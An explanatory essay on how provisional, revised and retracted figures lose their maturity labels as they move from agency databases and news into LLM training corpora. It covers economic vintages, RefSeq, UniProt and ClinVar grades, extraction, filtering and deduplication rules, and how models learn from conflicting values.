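| Benchmark month | Preliminary revision | Final, without seasonal adjustment | Final, with seasonal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
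| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | Due February 2027 |

The March 2026 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

In its tables, the agency marks recent figures with "(p)" for preliminary. The February 2026 release prints the old and new figures for every month of 2025, and only December has this mark. The unmarked months can still change. The next benchmark will affect figures from April 2025 onward, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions* explains that yearly updates to seasonal adjustment can reach back five years. The "(p)" therefore marks only the figures due for routine monthly revision.

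Outside the agency's tables, the label "preliminary" may be further from the number it describes. CBS News' *The U.S. labor market added 911,000 fewer jobs than earlier reported* leaves the word out of its headline and includes it in the second paragraph. A web index has picked up a test page on a Bureau of Labor Statistics server that gives the preliminary revision for March 2025 as −818,000, which was the previous year's figure. The page has a string of test text in the middle of a paragraph, where it is easy to overlook.

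### Archives of past vintages

Economists can look up many of the numbers that later revisions replaced. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark created the Philadelphia Fed's collection of data vintages, which goes back to November 1965. According to the St. Louis Fed (2001), each monthly vintage contains the data that was available to the public on the fifteenth of that month.

The St. Louis Fed runs FRED, a database of current economic statistics, and ALFRED, an archive that stores the previous version of a FRED series whenever the series changes (*Happy birthday, vintage data! Discover econ history with FRASER and ALFRED*, 2024). The St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Periods* explains that a program can request the data as they stood on a past date by adding a start date and an end date. With both dates set to February 25, 2026, a request for growth in the last quarter of 2025 should return 1.4 percent.

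If the program leaves the dates out, it gets today's values. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED® versus ALFRED®* defends this default on the grounds that most people want the most accurate information now available about the past. That suits someone who wants to know how fast the economy grew, but a developer who downloads FRED this way gets a single value for each period and can't tell from the data which older figures in news stories it replaced.

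ALFRED also has gaps. It usually has vintages only from the time a series joined FRED, the St. Louis Fed notes, and some statistical agencies don't keep old versions on their own websites. The vintages that exist can show very late revisions. The change in total employment for January 2008 first became positive in the vintage of February 4, 2011, three years after that month.

Some agencies keep their old files. The Census Bureau's *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026) records that the bureau released a corrected version of its January 2026 household survey file in March. It kept the original file, which the BLS had used for its January jobs report, in a separate archive.

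### Grades for genes, proteins and variants

Biological databases contain many records that nobody has reviewed individually, and most have no deadline for review. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) uses status codes to show how far records have been reviewed in RefSeq, its collection of reference sequences for genes and their products. A PROVISIONAL record links a sequence to a gene but has not been reviewed individually. For a VALIDATED record, staff have done an initial review and chosen the preferred sequence. For a REVIEWED record, NCBI staff or a collaborator have also assessed the available sequences and the scientific literature. Codes such as MODEL, PREDICTED and INFERRED mark records that rely on computer prediction.

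A PROVISIONAL sequence may be correct and stay the same after review. The share of records in each class depends heavily on the species, because curators concentrate on humans, mice and a few other well-studied animals, while software annotates most bacterial proteins. RefSeq gives each sequence a version number, which goes up only when the sequence changes. Citing the version number therefore identifies the exact sequence but doesn't show whether anyone had reviewed it.

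UniProt, the main database of protein sequences and functions, has two sections. In the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, curators read papers about a protein and summarize what it does. In the unreviewed section, TrEMBL, software assigns functions by rule, often from similarity to proteins that curators have already described. In early 2025, Swiss-Prot had about 570,000 entries and TrEMBL about 250 million, so curators had reviewed only about 0.2 percent. A developer who kept only reviewed entries would lose nearly all the known proteins, but keeping everything would risk systematic errors, because an automatic rule can give the same wrong function to thousands of related proteins.

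ClinVar, another NCBI database, collects laboratories' judgements about whether genetic variants cause disease. It rates the review behind each judgement from zero to four stars:

- Zero stars usually means that the laboratory gave no criteria for its judgement.
- One star means that a single laboratory gave its criteria, or that several did but disagreed.
- Two stars means that several laboratories gave their criteria and agreed.
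- Three stars means that an expert panel reviewed the variant.
- Four stars means that the judgement comes from a practice guideline.

Most variants have one star, and around one percent or fewer have three or four. The stars describe how the variant was reviewed, not how dangerous it is. A one-star variant can be labeled "pathogenic" (disease-causing), and an expert panel may later confirm or reject that label.

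### Death counts, preprints and retractions

The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counts deaths from death certificates. Certificates take weeks or months to arrive, so its provisional counts for recent weeks are usually too low. The agency puts "provisional" in the dataset's name and adds notes about incomplete reporting. Anyone who plots the weekly counts without reading the notes may think deaths are falling at the end of the chart when they are steady.

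Overdose deaths take longer still to count, because medical examiners often wait for toxicology tests. About four months after the deaths, the agency publishes two provisional figures, the number of deaths reported so far and a prediction that adjusts for missing reports. Final counts come out about a year after the calendar year ends. Unlike GDP estimates, which can be revised in either direction, recent death counts are usually too low, so a careful reader can allow for the error.

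Medical researchers also post preprints, early versions of papers that other scientists have not yet reviewed. The server medRxiv puts a notice on its preprints that they have not been peer reviewed and should not guide clinical practice. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19*, Fleerackers and colleagues (2022) examined news stories about preprints from the early months of the pandemic and found that only about half gave any sign that the research was uncertain, for example by calling it preliminary or unreviewed.

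A retraction happens after publication, when a journal withdraws a paper that has usually passed peer review. The journal publishes a notice and typically adds "RETRACTED" to the paper's title and to the PDF. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, also labels the record. Copies that people downloaded earlier stay unmarked.

Researchers who cite retracted papers seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages from biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction. Some of the others may come from articles finished before the retraction, when their authors could not have seen a notice.

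### When economists used the wrong vintage

Economists often judge past decisions using current data, although the people who made those decisions had only early figures. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, showed that this can change the conclusions. A working-paper version, Orphanides (1997), sets out the calculations in detail. It tests a formula that the economist John Taylor had proposed for the Federal Reserve's main interest rate:

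interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it could sustain. With inflation at 4 percent and output 2 percent below its sustainable level, the interest rate should be 6 percent under Taylor's formula. The formula had attracted attention because it seemed to match the Fed's decisions after 1987 surprisingly well.

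Orphanides calculated the recommended rate twice for each of the 24 quarters from 1987 to 1992. One calculation used the estimates Fed staff had prepared for the policy meeting around the middle of that quarter, and the other used data as they stood in late 1994. Both used the same general method to estimate how much the economy could sustainably produce.

The recommended rate was on average 0.96 percentage points higher with the later data than with the data officials had at the time. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.58 points, and the largest difference was 1.99 points. These differences are large, given that the actual rate's quarterly changes had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points. The formula also matched the Fed's decisions less closely with the earlier data.

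Orphanides attributes the average difference in the recommended rate mainly to the output gap, but the averages in the paper point to a more even split. The output gap averages 1.02 points higher in the later data, which adds 0.51 points to the rate. Inflation averages 0.30 points higher, which adds another 0.45.

With revised data, the Fed's interest rate in 1992 seemed lower than the formula recommended, and some observers explained this as a response to financial problems that were holding back the economy. With the data available at the time, the actual rate was higher than the formula recommended throughout the year, because the recovery looked weaker then than it did after several revisions. The observers had therefore explained a gap that officials would not have seen in 1992.

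Orphanides also estimated how strongly the Fed had responded to inflation. In a simple version of the calculation, the later data implied that the Fed raised its rate by 1.57 points for each point of inflation, compared with only 0.79 in the data from the time. A response below one would be alarming, because interest rates would rise by less than inflation. Orphanides thought it more likely that the Fed had been reacting to forecasts. When the calculation used staff forecasts for three or four quarters ahead, the response was again around 1.5 or higher. The data covered only 24 quarters, too few to show clearly which forecast horizon mattered most.

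Revisions to published figures account for only part of the differences. The staff estimates for the current quarter were forecasts made before the quarter ended, and the official measure of output changed from gross national product to GDP during the period. To see how much uncertainty remained after the quarter ended, Orphanides followed each recommendation for another year. Over that year, the recommendations moved by as much as 1.70 points, and much of this movement came after the first official figures were out.

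The curated data were the wrong choice in this case because only the provisional data can show what officials knew, even though the curated data give a better estimate of how the economy was doing in 1992. Orphanides (2002) applied the same reasoning to the 1970s, and argued that policy decisions economists have often criticised can fit a systematic approach when judged by the information available at the time.

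### Can a program read the flag?

In all three fields, a program can read at least some of the flags if it takes the data from the original database or index. This is easiest in biology, where each record includes its grade. In economics, the most reliable flag is the vintage date, which a program has to request. Medicine is less uniform because death counts, preprints and retractions each have their own system.

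| Data | What a program can read | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Vintage date in ALFRED | A request without dates returns only today's values |
| Payrolls | Vintage date in ALFRED, "(p)" in tables | Figures without "(p)" can also change |
| RefSeq | Status code in the record | The version number does not show the status |
| UniProt | "Reviewed" or "Unreviewed" in the entry | An entry can move between sections and keep its identifier |
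| ClinVar | Review status and stars | One star can mean one laboratory or several that disagree |
| US deaths | Name of the dataset, notes on completeness | How much a recent count will rise |
| Preprints | Type of record in publication indexes | Whether the results changed before journal publication |
| Retractions | Label in PubMed | Copies from before the retraction |

A news story reporting that the US economy grew by 1.4 percent at the end of 2025 has none of these codes. A program could still identify the figure as the advance estimate by looking up the quarter in ALFRED and finding the vintage that matches. This works for economic series with a good archive, but if the USGS has overwritten a provisional river flow, there may be no archived value to match.

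## How maturity flags are lost on the way into a training corpus

A maturity flag can be missing or lost at several points between an agency's database and a training corpus. Some numbers never had a flag, journalists leave out some flags, and the software that turns web pages into training text deletes more. A missing flag is a problem only if the number stays in the text, and the same software often deletes the number too.

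Developers often keep their methods for preparing training data secret, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out, so the best evidence comes from open corpora. These include FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as DCLM and Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open Olmo 3 models. The developers of these corpora describe their cleaning rules in detail but did not test how the rules affect maturity flags, so most of the effects described here are inferred from the rules.

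### Numbers without a flag at the source

The Census Bureau marks some revised figures in its Economic Census of US businesses with "(r)". According to its *Economic Census Errata Notes*, a corrected figure gets this mark only if it differs from the initial value by more than a certain percentage, which varies by program. The bureau makes smaller corrections without notice. It also uses the mark only when it reissues a table because of an error, so when a later table changes a preliminary figure from an earlier one, the new figure has no "(r)".

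Suppose a preliminary table lists an industry's sales as $52 billion and a later table lists them as $49 billion. The first table may still have "preliminary" in its title, but nothing beside the $49 billion shows that it replaced another number. A program that searched for "(r)" to find revisions would miss this revision.

Other flags are on a different page from the number. The USGS, for example, explains on a separate page how much its provisional data may change. A crawler, the program that collects web pages, saves each page as its own document, so a corpus may contain a streamflow value without the explanation.

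### First releases and revisions in the news

Press releases about GDP have "Advance Estimate" in the title, but journalists choose their own wording and may drop the flag, as CBS News did in its headline about job numbers. The best available measurement of this habit is a study of preprint coverage by Fleerackers and colleagues, who found no sign of uncertainty in about half of the news stories. Journalists who cover official statistics may omit such flags more or less often.

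If first releases also get more coverage than revisions, a corpus will contain more copies of the old number. Retracted papers offer a rough comparison. In *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021) compared 3,097 retracted articles with their retraction notices on a combined score for news and social media attention. They found no real difference overall. The article scored higher in 1,056 cases and the notice in 1,016, and the rest were tied.

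The result was very different for the 168 articles with substantial attention, meaning a score above 20. The article scored higher than its notice in 156 cases and lower in only 12. Ten notices got no attention. Part of this gap is expected, because the researchers chose these articles for their high scores, and a second score is usually lower than an unusually high first one.

Some of the attention to an article may also come from its retraction. Serghiou and colleagues could check this for articles retracted in the year before they collected their data. When they counted only the attention from before the retraction, 15 of these articles were still popular, and 14 scored higher than their retraction notices. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* describes a retracted COVID-19 paper about masks that got most of its tweets before the retraction, although the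 day of the retraction had the second most tweets.

Revisions of official statistics may get more attention than retractions, because agencies announce many of them on a fixed schedule. Large revisions can be major news, as were the cuts to the US job figures in August 2025. Agencies also revise some first releases too soon for them to get much coverage. The first magnitude in the Kamchatka tsunami messages stood for less than an hour, so many journalists probably wrote their stories after the revision. So the retraction results support a narrower expectation, that a widely reported first release will often get more coverage than a later, undramatic correction.

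### Turning a web page into plain text

Before web pages are used for training, a program called an extractor pulls the main text out of their HTML code and discards menus, advertisements and other repeated material, known as boilerplate. *AICC* (2025), which introduces a corpus built with a more careful extractor, counts footers as boilerplate and notes that extraction often corrupts tables, loses them or flattens them into unstructured text. Extraction can lose a maturity flag or its explanation, because agencies often put a status code in a table and explain it at the bottom of the page.

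*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three extractors used to build large open corpora. Nemotron-CC uses jusText, which generally removes tables. DCLM uses resiliparse, which keeps the contents of tables but sometimes runs columns together. FineWeb uses trafilatura, which is meant to preserve rows and columns but can lose what is in the cells. Dolma 3 also uses resiliparse, and *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, starts from the same trafilatura extraction.

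The invented river's web page might have a table with the row "January 14, 4,200, P" and a footer that reads "P = provisional". jusText would probably remove both the number and the flag. Resiliparse might keep the row as "January 14 4,200 P", or join the last two columns as "4,200P". If the extractor also dropped the footer, the P would remain without an explanation. A model might still learn what the letter means from other pages, although agencies' codes differ.

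Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of extractor matters by training models on text in which 20 percent came from pages with tables, then asking them questions about tables from Wikipedia. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9 out of 100, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. The test measured table reading, so it doesn't show how many status codes each extractor preserves.

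The extractor also affects which pages enter the corpus, because later filters run on the extracted text. When Li and colleagues applied DCLM's filters to the output of all three extractors, 61 percent of the pages that passed did so with only one extractor. A corpus might therefore include a news story about the 4,200 but omit the agency's correction only because of how the extractor handled the two pages.

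### Filters that delete lines and pages

Developers next remove text that looks like low-quality writing. Some of their rules delete individual lines, which can separate a number from its flag. C4, an older, widely used corpus, kept only lines ending in punctuation such as a full stop. *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer set of rules that deletes lines that have fewer than two words, are mostly capital letters, or contain only a date or time. The table shows the effect of these rules on invented lines from a page about the January flood.

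| Line on the page | C4's punctuation rule | Rules in *FLUX* |
|---|---|---|
| PROVISIONAL DATA SUBJECT TO REVISION | Deletes it | Delete it |
| Provisional | Deletes it | Delete it |
| 2026-02-14 | Deletes it | Delete it |
| Peak flow: 4,200 cubic metres per second | Deletes it | Keep it |
| The flood peaked at 4,200 cubic metres per second. | Keeps it | Keep it |
| This figure is provisional and may change. | Keeps it | Keep it |

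Both sets of rules keep a flag written in an ordinary sentence but remove one that stands alone as a heading or label. If the page had only the first five lines, both corpora would include the 4,200 without any sign that it was provisional.

FineWeb's developers tried C4's punctuation rule but rejected it because it removed about 30 percent of the text. Their milder version drops a whole page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation. They also drop a page if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A page of gauge readings would probably fail both tests, so the readings would be lost along with their flags. FineWeb does keep C4's rule that deletes any line mentioning "terms-of-use". This rule could remove a flag but leave the readings, because a disclaimer about provisional data might share a line with a link to such terms.

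The Dolma corpora have rules that filter out text with too many numbers. The original version dropped a page if fewer than 80 percent of its words contained letters, according to *DeGenTWeb* (2026). For Dolma 3, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing lines with too many digits. Dolma 3's developers also collected academic PDFs and dropped any that were more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers. A statistical agency's detailed tables would often fail these tests, but a news story quoting one figure from them would pass.

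*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, reports how many numbers such a filter removes. In the part from the Internet Archive, the developers dropped lines of four or more words if fewer than 55 percent of the words were alphabetic. These lines contained 52 percent of all the digits, and 47 percent of the four-digit strings between 1919 and 2029, which could be years. The shares may be quite different for modern web pages, since this material is old scanned publications.

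After filtering, Dolma 3's developers sorted pages by topic and scored their quality with a classifier. They discarded the lowest-scoring 40 percent in each topic and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. A well-written article about the flood could therefore appear seven times with the figure of 4,200, even if the agency's own page scored low and was discarded.

### Removing near-duplicate pages

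The web contains many copies of the same text, and developers remove most of them to avoid wasting computation. A page that an agency has updated with a revised number looks almost identical to the old version. FineWeb's software, which uses a method called MinHash, compares pages by the five-word sequences they share. The probability that it treats two pages as duplicates is

probability = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

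where s is the number of sequences the pages share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two pages together. Suppose a 300-word page about the flood changes only from 4,200 to 3,600. The change affects five of its 296 sequences, so the pages share 291 out of 301, and s is about 0.97. The software is then practically certain to match them. Even with changes in four separate places, s would be 0.87 and the probability of a match more than 99 percent.

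FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen page from each group of duplicates. If nine websites have copied the early version of a page and one has the revised version, an early copy has a 90 percent chance of surviving. The surviving page keeps any flag it had, but the corpus loses the other version, which would have shown that the number changed. Deduplication would normally keep a reporter's new article about the revision, because it would share few word sequences with the old page.

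FineWeb removes duplicates only within each of its 96 snapshots of the web. If a page gave a figure as 4,200 in one snapshot and 3,600 in a later one, both versions can stay in the corpus. Penedo and colleagues had first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, but this deleted up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest ones, and what remained was worse than what they had removed.

Dolma 3's developers instead kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-duplicates. This favours the 3,600 figure if the agency has updated its page, but a crawler can visit an old copy of the 4,200 figure after it visits the agency's site, in which case the old copy is kept. The developers had also divided the corpus into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates only within each part. If they assigned pages at random, two versions of a page had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same part,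 so most such pairs would never have been compared.

Removing repeated passages within pages is a greater threat to standard notices. Dolma 3's software looks for any passage of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 words of English, that occurs more than once. *Olmo 3* is inconsistent about whether one copy remains, but in either case a long disclaimer that an agency puts on thousands of pages would disappear from nearly all of them. A short label such as "Provisional" is safe from this rule unless it is part of a longer repeated passage. The software can also remove unique text between repeated passages if repeated text makes up at least 80 percent of the combined stretch, so a page where only the river's name and flow are unique could lose the flow figure too.

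A formula in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, shows why common notices suffer most. They consider a corpus whose pages are divided at random into N parts, and software that deletes a passage wherever it finds two or more copies in one part. For a passage with C copies, the expected share that survives is

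share kept = (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With 50 parts, 98 percent of a passage's copies survive if it has two copies, about 14 percent if it has 100, and almost none if it has 500. Wang and colleagues propose a method that deliberately follows a similar curve. It removes long passages more aggressively because they found that long repeated passages were often page templates, fixed disclaimers or copied text.

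The method also replaces dates, prices and statistics with placeholders before it compares passages, so "The flood peaked at 4,200" and "The flood peaked at 3,600" count as the same sentence. If the software removes some copies, it keeps those with the lowest document numbers, regardless of which value is newer. Passages with only a few copies mostly survive, so the risk is greatest for widely copied text.

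Hiding numbers in this way is an old technique. *CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that replaced numbers with 0 before removing duplicate paragraphs. *Matina* (2025) describes a Persian corpus whose pipeline removes numbers and treats all days of the week as the same, in order to catch websites that repost similar material every day. Daily flow bulletins and weekly death counts fit that description. FineWeb's developers tested a version that treated numbers as 0 when comparing groups of three lines, but the resulting models were worse, and the developers did not adopt it.

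### Which dates a corpus keeps

FineWeb stores each page's web address, crawl date, snapshot name and the location of the original file in Common Crawl, but it has no field for the publication date. *CORTEX* (2026), which compares several pipelines, lists FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC as pipelines that extract no such metadata from the pages themselves. CORTEX's developers added trafilatura to their own pipeline because resiliparse does not reliably find publication dates. DCLM's pages do have a crawl date and a record number, which Li and colleagues used to identify them.

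These fields are stored beside the text, and a model normally trains on the text alone unless the developer adds the fields to it. Even then, the crawl date would only partly replace a maturity flag. A flow value on a page saved before the agency approved the 3,600 must be provisional, but a value on a page saved afterwards could be provisional or approved, because old news stories stay online for years.

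A corpus may also contain only the provisional value because it ends before the final one is published. Dolma 3's web pages run to December 31, 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its preliminary benchmark revision for March 2024 in August 2024 and the final, much smaller one in February 2025, so the corpus could contain only the preliminary revision. No cleaning rule could have prevented this, but keeping the word "preliminary" would have shown that the number might change.

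### How common are unlabelled provisional values?

The papers on FineWeb and Dolma 3 report counts of tokens, pages and duplicates, but not of provisional values, so the share of provisional values that have lost their flags is unknown for both corpora. The corpora's cleaning rules very likely removed some flags, though several factors may limit the number.

Crawlers mostly find pages by following links, so they miss data that a website shows only after someone fills in a query form. Much of the data in agency databases, including old river readings and economic vintages, is available mainly through such forms. Publishers can also ask not to be crawled or put their articles behind a paywall, and the crawler that collected Dolma 3's PDFs complied with such requests and did not bypass paywalls. Provisional values probably reach a corpus mostly through press releases, news stories and reports.

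In that kind of text, the flag is often part of a sentence, and none of the rules described here removes "preliminary" or "advance estimate" from the middle of a sentence it keeps. Dates in sentences also survive, and a reader who knows the release schedule can often use them to work out which estimate a story used. Removing exact copies also reduces the advantage of first releases, because a news agency's story that appears unchanged on 200 websites becomes one document in Dolma 3.

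Researchers could count unlabelled values directly, at least for statistics with good archives. They could start with US GDP growth, choose quarters in which the first release and the current value differ clearly, and take every published value from ALFRED. They could then use a search index to find passages in the corpus that mention both the quarter and a growth rate. *Koala* (2023) describes an index of this general type, built to measure how much a text overlaps with training corpora. For each passage, the researchers would record which estimate it gives and whether a word such as "advance", "preliminary" or "initial" appears nearby. They would need to check a sample by hand, since "1.4 percent" might refer to inflation.

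This would show how many values lack a flag in the finished corpus, but not where they lost it. FineWeb records each page's original file, so researchers could open the original page and check whether the flag was there before cleaning. If it was, the cleaning software removed it, and if not, the agency or the journalist had left it out. Researchers would also have to search the original pages for numbers that cleaning removed entirely, because a count of only the finished corpus would miss them. The same approach would work for earthquake magnitudes, but much less well for river flows, which lack a public archive of old values.

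## What a model learns from two versions of the same number

When a training corpus gives two values for a flood's peak and the surrounding text doesn't distinguish them, a language model learns roughly how often each value appears. When asked for the peak, it usually gives the more common value, even if the agency has withdrawn it. A flag, a date or a named source can change the answer, but experiments suggest none of them does so reliably.

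### Eighty documents against twenty

Suppose that 100 documents about the invented January flood survive the cleaning. Eighty give the peak as 4,200 and 20 give it as 3,600, with the same kind of wording before the number. For each document, the training software computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual number. If p is the probability of 4,200 and 3,600 gets the rest, the average loss is

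average loss = −0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when p is 0.8. It is 0.69 for an even split and 0.93 if the model gives 4,200 a probability of 0.99, since each of the 20 documents with 3,600 then adds a large loss. The minimum matches the documents' proportions because raising the probability of a document's number reduces that document's loss at a rate proportional to 1 divided by that probability. At 0.8 and 0.2 the two groups balance, since 80 divided by 0.8 and 20 divided by 0.2 both equal 100.

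The answer a user sees also depends on how the program turns probabilities into text. If it always picks the most likely continuation, it answers 4,200 every time, and would do so even if the documents were split 51 to 49. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one in five answers will be 3,600.

The model's most likely answer depends on how many training passages contain each number, not on how many web pages do. If 70 of the 80 documents were exact copies of one news agency story, removing duplicates would leave 11 documents with 4,200 and 20 with 3,600, and the most likely answer would change from 4,200 to 3,600. Dolma 3 repeats its best pages, which can instead increase how many passages contain a given number.

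The calculation also assumes that the model has learned the fact at all. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to one billion parameters (adjustable weights) on Wikipedia and tested them on factual questions. The models got up to 66 percent right when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the corpus, but only 7.4 percent overall. Such a model might be trained on a hundred documents about a minor river and still be unable to recall the flood.

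Large commercial models also tend to give only one side of a disagreement. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They asked 32 models these questions without letting the models look anything up. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52 percent of the questions and only one for 45 percent.

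Models gave only one account more often when the numbers of documents supporting the two accounts were more unequal. They gave both more often when the rarer account had more documents. This fits the frequency calculation, but it is a correlation, and Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public corpus because most developers don't disclose their training data. Their questions also cover many kinds of disagreement, not only revised figures.

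### What a flag or a date changes

If some of the 100 documents include a maturity flag before the number, as in "the approved peak flow was 3,600", the flag splits the documents into two contexts, and the frequency calculation applies to each separately. The table shows the probability of 4,200 that minimises the loss.

| Documents with a flag | Question without the flag | Question with the flag |
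|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – |
| "Approved" in 15 of the 20 with 3,600 | 94% | 0% |
| "Provisional" in 60 of the 80 with 4,200 | 50% | 100% |
| "Provisional" in 70 of the 80 with 4,200 | 33% | 100% |
| "Provisional" in half of each group | 80% | 80% |

Marking the approved values helps a user who asks for "the approved peak flow", but it makes the answer to a plain question worse. It moves the 15 best documents into a different context, leaving 80 documents with the provisional value and five with the approved one in the plain context. Marking the provisional values improves the plain answer, because it takes copies of 4,200 out of that context. The last row shows that a flag used inconsistently has no effect.

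A flag's usefulness for training is how much it lowers the smallest possible loss. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, show that for dates this equals the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the date reveals about the value once it is known which fact is meant. Adding "approved" to 15 documents lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.19, and so does adding "provisional" to 70. Training therefore rewards a model about equally for using either flag, even though the two flags move the plain answer in opposite directions.

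The position of the flag matters too. These models predict text from left to right, so in a table row that reads "4,200 P", the P comes too late to help predict the 4,200. The model may learn to write a P after the number, but training on the row still makes it more likely to predict 4,200 when no flag comes before the number.

Another problem is that the date in a sentence about a flood is usually the date of the flood, so "On January 14 the river peaked at" can continue with either number. The publication date is more informative, but writers keep copying the old value. If 60 of the 80 documents with 4,200 appeared before the agency approved 3,600 and the other 20 appeared afterwards, the model's answers to a question about what was known in December would still be split evenly between the two numbers.

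The order of the training documents also affects whether a model uses dates. Zhao and Zhu wrote synthetic biographies of 25,000 people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, with a year on all, half or none of the records. They trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on the records, either in random order or with each person's records in chronological order. With dated records in random order, the models learned to answer correctly for different years, because conflicting values appeared close together and only the year distinguished them. In chronological order, neighbouring records mostly agreed, so using the year hardly lowered the loss, and the models did best on the period they had seen last.

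This suggests that, for the flood, a model trained on shuffled text could learn to use publication dates, whereas one trained in chronological order would tend to follow the most recent documents. The models trained chronologically also needed 27 to 58 percent fewer steps to learn a new value than those trained in random order. However, a changed job differs from a revision because both employers were right in their own year.

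The calculation treats flagged and unflagged text as separate contexts, but a real model uses the same weights for both, so a number it learns with a warning can reappear without one. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on synthetic documents containing false claims. In some versions, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices reduced belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. A peak flow of 4,200 is plausible, and "subject to revision" is a much milder warning than those notices. But official notices appear in many documents, so a model may have more chances to learn what they mean.

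Models do react to hedges in a prompt, the text they receive along with a question. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented 18 models with false statements in 19 styles, such as "The capital of France might be London". Statements with "might" persuaded the models less often than statements in most other styles, while formal wording and appeals to authority persuaded them more often. A news story that attributes 4,200 to the national water agency would have both formal wording and an appeal to authority. These results are about prompts, so they don't show that a hedge in a training document weakens what the model remembers.

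### Scattered errors and coherent errors

Scattered errors do less damage than errors that agree, even if training does not favour the truth. If 40 documents give the correct figure of 3,600 and 60 others each contain a different typing mistake, the correct figure gets a probability of 0.4 and each mistake gets 0.01, so the most likely answer is right. If the 60 documents all give 4,200 instead, that wrong figure gets a probability of 0.6 and becomes the most likely answer.

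To find out whether training also favours correct answers beyond this effect, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the possible mistakes. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

correct share = P(correct solution) / [P(correct solution) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

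A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50 percent. In one corpus the errors were random, so a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

| Correct share, by parameters | 3.5 million | 12 million | 26 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
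| Random errors | 18.6% | 31.6% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| Coherent false rules | 43.5% | 45.8% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| One fixed amount added to the first product | 62.6% | 63.0% | 57.5% | 55.6% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured correct solutions over random errors. Smaller models spread some probability over wrong answers that never occurred in the corpus, so their low figures don't mean that they favoured errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the smallest model still gave wrong answers about a third of the total probability.

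The models did not favor correct solutions over those that followed coherent false rules at any size. The correct solutions' shares were slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter text. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3 percent at 86 million parameters.

The last row of the table is an exception. Its false rule added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the other steps correct. Although this rule is also coherent, the models favored the correct solutions at every size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it remains unclear when a model will favor correct solutions over a coherent error.

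In larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), the correct share was between 54 and 57 percent against random errors and within one percentage point of 50 percent against coherent rules. Krestnikov also tried errors that varied from problem to problem but were learnable, because one digit in the problem determined the error. The correct share then fell to 43–45 percent. The models may have learned the false pattern, or their arithmetic predictions may have become less certain, but the saved data don't show which.

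A further test used the same proportions as the flood example. When 80 percent of the solutions followed the coherent false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 90 percent of cases. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would do so every time. With 60 percent false solutions, the tested model did so in 72 percent of cases.

Earlier research often compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which exaggerates the preference for truth when errors are scattered. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution over the random error in 87 percent of cases. Krestnikov used this kind of comparison in the first version of the paper and has since withdrawn several of its claims, including the claim that models resist false rules more strongly when the rules are more complicated.

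The type of error still affects what a model writes. When it solved problems by picking the most likely text at each step, the 86-million-parameter model got 53 percent right after training with random errors and 36 percent right after training with coherent ones. Some of that gap may arise because random errors split the probability among different wrong answers.

### Is a widely copied first release a coherent error?

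When many documents repeat a wrong first release, the error is coherent in the simple sense that the same value recurs, and each copy raises the probability a model gives to that value. Writers also use the value in calculations, for example by reporting that the flood, at 4,200, was 700 above the previous record of 3,500. In a model's training data, the 4,200 would then agree with the calculations around it, much as the USGS's overestimates for the Skagit floods agreed with each other.

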